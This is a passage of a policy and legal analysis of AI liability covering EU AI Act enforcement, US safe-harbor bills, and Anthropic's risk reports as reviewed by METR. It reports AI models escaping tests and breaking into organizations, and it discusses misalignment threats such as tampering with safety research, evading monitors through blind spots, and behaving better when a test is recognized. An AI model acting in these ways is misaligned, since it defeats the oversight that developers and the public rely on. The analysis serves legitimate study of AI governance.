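The Commission also has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, none of which requires harm. They include breaking the Act, giving misleading information, ignoring a request for safeguards or a recall, and refusing access for an evaluation. A careful provider whose model contributes to a disaster may owe no fine.

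### What has happened since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still began on August 2, 2026, as planned.

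The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and only then risks a fine for not answering.

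The summer's break-ins made these questions more urgent. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link recalls to specific incidents.

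Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, wrote in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies test their models in environments the models can't break out of. On October 9 the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall.

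### Whether the Act covers models under test

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin doubt that it does. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used only for research, development or prototyping.

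The exclusion gives OpenAI only limited protection. One of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released, so OpenAI's duties for that model had begun. Article 55 also refers to risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if providers could ignore everything that happens before release.

Unreleased models are the harder case. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others. Running a hacking evaluation probably isn't such a use, but having a model write the code for a company's products might be. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have to wait until a model is on sale before acting on what went wrong in testing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported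 that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a provider could challenge such an evaluation on the same ground.

### Open-weight models

The Act gives open-weight providers some relief. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the relief applies if the license lets anyone freely use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. According to the Commission's guidelines, a license that bans commercial use or restricts companies with many users doesn't qualify.

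The relief from paperwork ends if the model carries systemic risk:

| Duty | Open-weight model without systemic risk | Open-weight model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
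| Evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

A Chinese laboratory that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations therefore has much the same duties in Europe as OpenAI, if the model is available there. Security is a partial exception, because the Code requires a provider to protect the weights only until it publishes them.

The provider's assessment before publication matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once others have downloaded them. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a cutoff of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than that, so whoever removes them will rarely have any duties under these rules. The original provider has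 to allow for the possibility that someone will remove the safeguards when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Compensation for victims

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Each country's own law still governs negligence claims.

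The EU did pass a new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly makes software a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A general-purpose model should also count as a product, at least as a component of a chatbot or another system, although the directive doesn't mention such models by name.

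Liability under the directive is strict, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

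If a criminal uses the company's model to shut down a hospital's network and a patient is injured because a machine fails, the patient can sue under the directive. The hospital has no claim, because only natural persons can claim and the directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. Hugging Face would have no claim under it either. The criminal's part in the attack would not by itself reduce the company's liability, but the patient would have to persuade a court that a model is defective if a determined attacker can get past its refusals, which courts have not yet settled.

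A breach of the AI Act could help the patient's case, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It is unclear whether Article 55 contains such requirements, since it tells providers to manage risks but doesn't specify how safe a model must be. If courts decide that it does, a skipped evaluation could cost a provider far more in damages than in fines. The new directive also no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for a series of identical defects, as the old one did.

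The company has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although some countries may exclude it. This defense might cover the new way around the refusals that somebody invents in June. But once the company learns of the flaw, it can be liable for failing to supply a safety update if it still controls the model.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model isn't liable under it. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is less clearly exempt, because courts may consider that commercial. Anyone who builds a free model into a commercial product is also liable for defects in the model, and can't pass the claim on to the volunteer.

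## Safe-harbor bills that trade published safety plans for protection from suits

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that punish large developers for not publishing a safety plan. A safe harbor instead rewards developers for publishing a plan or obtaining a certificate. If their models later cause harm, the victims can recover less from them, or nothing. Four American proposals from 2025 and 2026 included such protections, but none of these protections had become law by early December 2026.

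### Immunity, a presumption and a cap

Immunity blocks a claim even if the victims can prove that the developer was careless. Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful until the victims produce evidence that it wasn't. A cap lets the victims win but limits their damages to a fixed sum.

These protections differ in how much reason they leave a developer to take care. Suppose a $20 million monitoring system would cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 3% to 1.5%. Victims can recover only for a disaster that the system would have prevented, so a developer that leaves it out faces expected damages of

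0.015 × $2 billion = $30 million.

That is more than the system costs, so leaving it out is careless under Learned Hand's formula, and the threat of a suit is a good reason to buy it. A safe harbor changes the calculation:

| Protection | Expected damages without the system | Does liability make it worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | Yes |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $30 million × the victims' chance of winning | Only if they would win more than two-thirds of the time |
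| Cap of $500 million | $7.5 million | No |
| Immunity | Nothing | No |

The table assumes that victims with a good claim always sue and win, except in the row for the presumption. A cap would have to exceed about $1.33 billion for liability alone to justify the purchase. Congress caps liability for nuclear accidents, but none of the four AI proposals relies on a cap.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would have shielded

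Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. Developers of these models "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if they meet certain conditions.

Critical harm means much the same as in New York's original RAISE Act: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. As under SB 53, the definition excludes an attack that a criminal directs step by step, so victims of such an attack could still sue the developer for negligence.

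Under the size threshold, a developer whose careless release helped someone cause $900 million in damage with a chemical weapon could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. In court, the developer would therefore have a reason to argue for a higher damage estimate, and the victims for a lower one.

### What the developer had to do

A developer qualifies for protection only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, so a developer that never looked for a danger it should have known about would usually keep its protection. A developer that studied the danger and released the model anyway might lose it.

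The developer must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report at the time of release. The protocol covers seven topics, including tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but a "high-level summary" of each is enough. The developer must explain "whether and how" it will use outside evaluators, which seems to allow it to use none. It can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information.

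Nobody would have judged the protocol's quality, because the bill gives no agency the job of reading it and doesn't require the tests or safeguards to be adequate. After a disaster, a court could check whether the protocol covered the seven topics and whether the developer had followed it. In the Monday example, a protocol that allowed release after one successful bypass in a week of testing would probably have qualified for protection. A developer that promised to monitor its model after release and then didn't might also have kept it, because the bill only requires the developer to have followed the protocol before release.

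There were also easier ways to comply. A developer with a similar protocol would have counted as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice, or if it gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. A developer could satisfy the clause on the European rules by agreeing to them, even if it did not meet them. Complying with another state's similar framework would also have been enough.

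OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had committed to the European Code, and SB 53 required large developers to publish frameworks and reports, so the Illinois bill would have given them immunity largely for things they were already doing.

### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduces "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses use them (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company also hoped state laws would inform a national framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* called OpenAI's support a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

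Immunity doesn't make a model safer, so OpenAI's argument depends on the conditions that require developers to publish safety plans. Those conditions might have improved the behavior of developers that no law yet required to publish a plan, such as start-ups below SB 53's revenue threshold, but they would have added little for OpenAI.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is close to true for the disasters the bill covered, but it overstates the bill as a whole, which left developers liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public plans for safety and child protection and made developers liable for some harms to children.

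Two law professors also criticized the bill in Munis' article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low", because the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil, the advocate of strict liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would give so little in return for near-total protection from liability for extreme events.

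The bill never came to a vote. The Senate extended its committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted its audit law instead. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported that law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for mandatory, FAA-style outside testing of frontier models, with the power to block the release of models that fail.

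### California's SB 813 and private certifiers

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813 (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2025), developers would have needed outside certification to get protection from suits. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify that developers took heightened care and followed best practices. If a model was certified when someone was injured, the developer would have had a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage. The only exception was intentional misconduct, so the defense would have covered even reckless developers, whatever the size of the harm.

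The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described this as "near total immunity" and noted that it also covered businesses using a certified model. In the committee's example, a company puts certified self-driving software into its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned that businesses would have a reason not to check a certified model for dangers, since a company that found none could hardly be accused of causing harm on purpose.

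The certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient, as auditors do when developers choose and pay them, and each would have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Opponents from three advocacy groups pointed out that a developer would keep its protection from suits even while the certifier was preparing to withdraw the certificate.

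In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which victims could overcome with contrary evidence. Victims suing for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption probably wouldn't have stopped many who had good evidence, though it might have discouraged weaker claims.

By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not list it among the bill's provisions, and the trade association TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

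Governor Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. In a suit over harm, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". SB 1047 would have given a developer's safety protocol similar weight. OpenAI supported the law, while the Business Software Alliance objected to a California-specific auditing regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

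### Dean Ball's private governance

Ball (2025) worked out a similar plan in more detail in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. Developers who chose to be certified would face yearly audits. In return, they would get protection from all tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

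The protection would not cover what a developer's systems do while the developer is using or testing them. Ball says that OpenAI, for example, should probably be liable if one of its models escapes from a test and defrauds people online. His plan would therefore not have protected OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

Ball also tries to deter lenient certifiers. If the commission revokes a certifier's license, every developer that relied on it loses protection, so companies would have a reason to avoid a certifier that was careless with their rivals. Revocation might be hard to carry out, though, if one certifier covered most of the industry. It would also come too late for people already harmed, unless developers lost protection for past incidents as well.

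One variant would give developers full protection from suits only for incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, they would have either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. SB 3444 did the reverse, protecting developers only from suits over the largest disasters.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in June 2025. The bill deals with errors rather than attacks. A developer would be immune if a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client and the product made a mistake. The professional would remain responsible to the client.

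The conditions for immunity are fairly demanding. Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results and limitations. It must also publish the model's specification, including instructions that users normally can't see. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and must justify each redaction in writing. Once it discovers a new and material kind of failure, it must update these documents within 30 days or lose immunity for any harm the delay causes. The immunity doesn't cover reckless or willful misconduct.

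The RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", as Lummis argued in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). But it would still excuse ordinary carelessness, because its definition of an error includes false outputs that a reasonable developer could have expected to cause harm. A doctor can check a suggested dose against a reference book, but may have no way to check how a model read a scan. The bill had no cosponsors, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after its introduction.

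### Who pays for $2 billion in damage

Suppose a developer leaves out the $20 million monitoring system because its staff carelessly underestimate the danger. The developer publishes a safety plan that doesn't mention such a system, and follows the plan. A criminal then uses the model to cause $2 billion in property damage that the system would have prevented. The criminal has no money, and the victims can prove that the developer was careless.

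| Rule | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $2 billion | Nothing |
| SB 3444, if the criminal used a chemical weapon | Nothing | $2 billion |
| SB 3444, if the criminal directed a cyberattack | $2 billion | Nothing |
| SB 813 of March 2025, with a certificate | Nothing | $2 billion |
| SB 813 with the presumption, or as enacted | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Ball's main proposal, with a certificate | Nothing | $2 billion |
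| Ball's variant with a $500 million limit | $2 billion | Nothing |
| RISE Act | $2 billion | Nothing |

The RISE Act doesn't help this developer because the criminal isn't a professional serving a client. If an engineer had instead relied on the model's faulty calculations for a client's dam, the developer would be immune. The client could sue the engineer, but the engineer would be very unlikely to have $2 billion.

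SB 3444 is the only one of these proposals under which publishing and following a plan is enough to protect the developer. Ball's proposal and the first SB 813 would also have required a certificate, which is a real advantage because a competent certifier might have insisted on the monitoring system. But if the certifier missed the problem too, the victims would bear the resulting loss. The table's figures also apply only if the developer has $2 billion. If it doesn't, some of the loss falls on the victims even without a safe harbor.

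### Whether courts are worse than certifiers

Ball objects to courts mainly because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the industry's first real standards, in whatever order accidents led to lawsuits. Most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they set few precedents. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money, who may not be the most to blame. He warns that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

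A certifier could publish its standards in advance and revise them as models change. According to SB 813's findings, a lower risk of lawsuits encourages investment and adherence to best practices. This seems right, if incomplete, because a developer can't easily follow a standard that a jury will set five years later.

A legislature can get published standards without giving up liability. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A developer that meets a certifier's standards therefore has a strong defense if those standards are good, while immunity prevents a court from correcting them if they are poor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected certified developers to do the minimum and stop looking for new dangers. SB 3444 carried a greater risk of this because developers would have set the minimum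 themselves.

Ball also compares AI to telephones and electricity. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with a computer. But he concedes that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The comparison is a better argument for protecting developers that accept close supervision than for protecting those that publish a plan.

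### Safe harbors in other fields

State cybersecurity laws are the closest precedent. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense to tort claims over data breaches if they maintain and follow a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses.

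An Ohio company writes its own program but has to measure it against a framework that others wrote. SB 3444 included no such outside framework. Few published court decisions seem to have depended on these defenses, and there is little evidence on whether they have reduced breaches. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader version in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

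The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002, protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product and decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and the seller's liability for a terrorist attack can't exceed that amount. Victims get less than their full losses, but insurance is available to pay them. MGM Resorts invoked the act after a gunman fired from its Las Vegas hotel in 2017 and killed 60 people. The company later settled with the victims for $800 million, so no court decided whether the act applied.

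Removing liability doesn't always make people less safe. In 1994 Congress ended most suits against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes became less likely to crash after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. This finding gives some support to the RISE Act, since doctors and lawyers can check a model's work, but much less to SB 3444, because people near a chemical attack can't do anything about how a developer tested its model.

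Ball uses vaccines to show that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, but about 85% under the federal vaccine program, which pays for injuries without proof of fault. Congress created that program in 1986 when it limited suits against vaccine makers, and a tax on each dose funds it. The FDA also has to approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it. None of the four AI proposals included a compensation fund or required approval before release.

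## Anthropic's risk reports and what outside reviewers found

Any law that relies on a developer's own safety determination assumes that this determination is decent evidence about the model. Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of that assumption because they are unusually detailed and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has checked several against nonpublic material. Twice in 2026, METR agreed with a rating but found Anthropic's case for it inadequate.

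### What a report contains

Anthropic publishes the reports under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the current version's fundamental design principle. The company must make a strong argument about risk rather than meet a fixed limit, and it can change the policy. Between its February and August reports, it revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

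The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and describes the risks as of July 15. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, called only "Model 2", that Anthropic was using internally. A regulator that approved only releases would have had no occasion to examine Model 2. The report considers these threats:

- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings.** A model with access to an organization's systems tampers with them or with its decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.
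- **Automated research.** Models speed up research so much that humans lose control or power shifts abruptly within or between countries.
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** A model helps someone make a known weapon or a novel one.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". It also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had made the earlier assessment without knowing about the gap, and nothing suggests that the assessment was dishonest.

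No outsider has to agree to a rating. Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, is now the responsible scaling officer. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent.

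The public gets a redacted version. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that could help people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing it. METR and an internal team saw the full text and commented on the redactions.

The published part can still embarrass Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists disclosures including that the company trained a production model directly on misaligned behavior and that, in one case, unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to look safe would probably have left these out.

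### How Anthropic gets to "low"

For misalignment, Anthropic's reasoning amounts to multiplying three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail.

It then assesses these in words, not numbers, for different kinds of misalignment:

| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stops it | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
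| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Rated together with harm | Low expected harm | Likely |

Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If the claim is true, finding no sign of a serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one. But a model that can fool the tests may also be able to fool the monitors, so several ratings could be wrong at once if the claim is false.

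The argument about safeguards assumes that a misaligned model would usually try something harmful more than once, that monitors would see many of the attempts and catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. Suppose monitors catch 30% of attempts and a model makes ten. The chance that they miss all ten is

0.7^10 ≈ 3%.

If the monitors catch only 10% of attempts, the chance that they miss all ten rises to about 35%. Both figures assume that the monitors are equally likely to catch each attempt, regardless of whether they missed the others. If the model has found a blind spot, the monitors may be no more likely to catch one of ten attempts than to catch a single attempt.

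### METR's review of October 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

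The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples, redacted from the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the calculation above, a reader of the public version might assume 30% when the full version supported a lower figure.

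A rating that depends on a model's capabilities being limited can also go out of date quickly. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR thought, partly based on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably still could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

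METR had reached a similar verdict on the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. The staff survey that Anthropic cited was small, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned to correct the public version.

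### How fast AI was speeding up research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's progress. In the public August report, the company said AI had sped up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

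METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

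The sentence about a factor of two was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But it left out the uncertainty in that estimate, and a reader could not have known how close the company thought it was.

METR also directly studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They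 guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

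McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since a faster race could be dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. Outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the redactions without seeing the redacted text.

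### Tests that a model may recognize

A developer can report every test honestly and still be misled, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

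Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. A sound model always passes the test, while a misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If the misaligned model recognizes the test and passes 95% of the time, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 10%.

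The developer has the same clean result in both cases, but in the second it has learned almost nothing.

A model can consider that it is in a test and act as it would anyway, and one that suspects a test even during ordinary work may behave well there too, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. But it leaves testers with very few cases in which the model didn't consider the possibility, so they have little to compare. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its August report and conceded that test awareness might be more common than it believed. METR (2026) had already made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, which it reviewed in March. OpenAI's proxy tests for GPT-5.3-Codex had a simpler weakness, since they didn't directly measure the autonomy in question.

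### When an honest determination is wrong

Even if Anthropic's "low" risk rating was wrong and a model it covered was hiding a dangerous form of misalignment, the company would probably have broken no rule against false statements. It believed the rating, gave its reasons and listed the weaknesses of its tests. SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith, and perjury under the first drafts of SB 1047 required a knowing falsehood.

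Requiring a company to follow its own rules might not help either. Anthropic's binding document under SB 53 is its separate compliance framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use, which was the only use Anthropic was making of Model 2. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

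SB 53 wouldn't require Anthropic to fix the model either, because, unlike the law on cars, it sets no standard for the product itself. The European Commission could still find the company's precautions inadequate, but could fine it only if it had acted intentionally or negligently. If the mistake led to a disaster, victims could sue for negligence, but a developer that had used the best available tests would have a good defense.

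Outside reviews can gradually weaken that defense. After METR explained in October why the argument was inadequate, Anthropic would have had a harder time calling it reasonable in its next report. A company that never invites reviewers avoids this difficulty.

### What a reviewer would need to see

Full access to the report wouldn't be enough to catch a mistake of this kind, because a sincere author leaves out what he or she doesn't know. A reviewer would need at least:

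- the models themselves, including unreleased ones, with their reasoning visible and their safeguards switched off where necessary;
- records of real internal use, chosen by the reviewer, since a model is less likely to suspect a test there;
- permission to stage harmful actions and see whether the monitors catch them;
- details of training, including whether the company rewarded or punished the reasoning that its monitors read.

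Access to a model's internal workings could help reviewers assess whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested, and some kinds of misbehavior became more common. An outside reviewer with access to the weights could repeat this experiment on a newer model.

METR has had only some of this access. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It could run its own tests for only ten business days. For the November assessment, it saw data on unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to use the models.

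In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people got workspace, company equipment and internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. A standing team is better suited to detecting misalignment than a review just before release, because it can follow a model through months of internal use.

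*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and METR's people are too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but its reviews have been critical enough to show that its access has some value.

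Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. She says outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing and publishing evidence, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Her proposal conflicts directly with Anthropic's redactions.

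### Statements to investors

Anthropic filed an S-1 registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October. In a November 10 amendment, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A falsehood in a securities registration statement can cost a company much more than one in a risk report. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares registered under the statement can sue the company if the statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

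A rating such as "low" is an opinion, though, and a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that an opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. If a company told investors that AI had "not yet" doubled its pace but left out that its own staff thought it plausibly had, investors could reasonably argue that the omission misled them, provided they could show that it mattered to the value of the shares.

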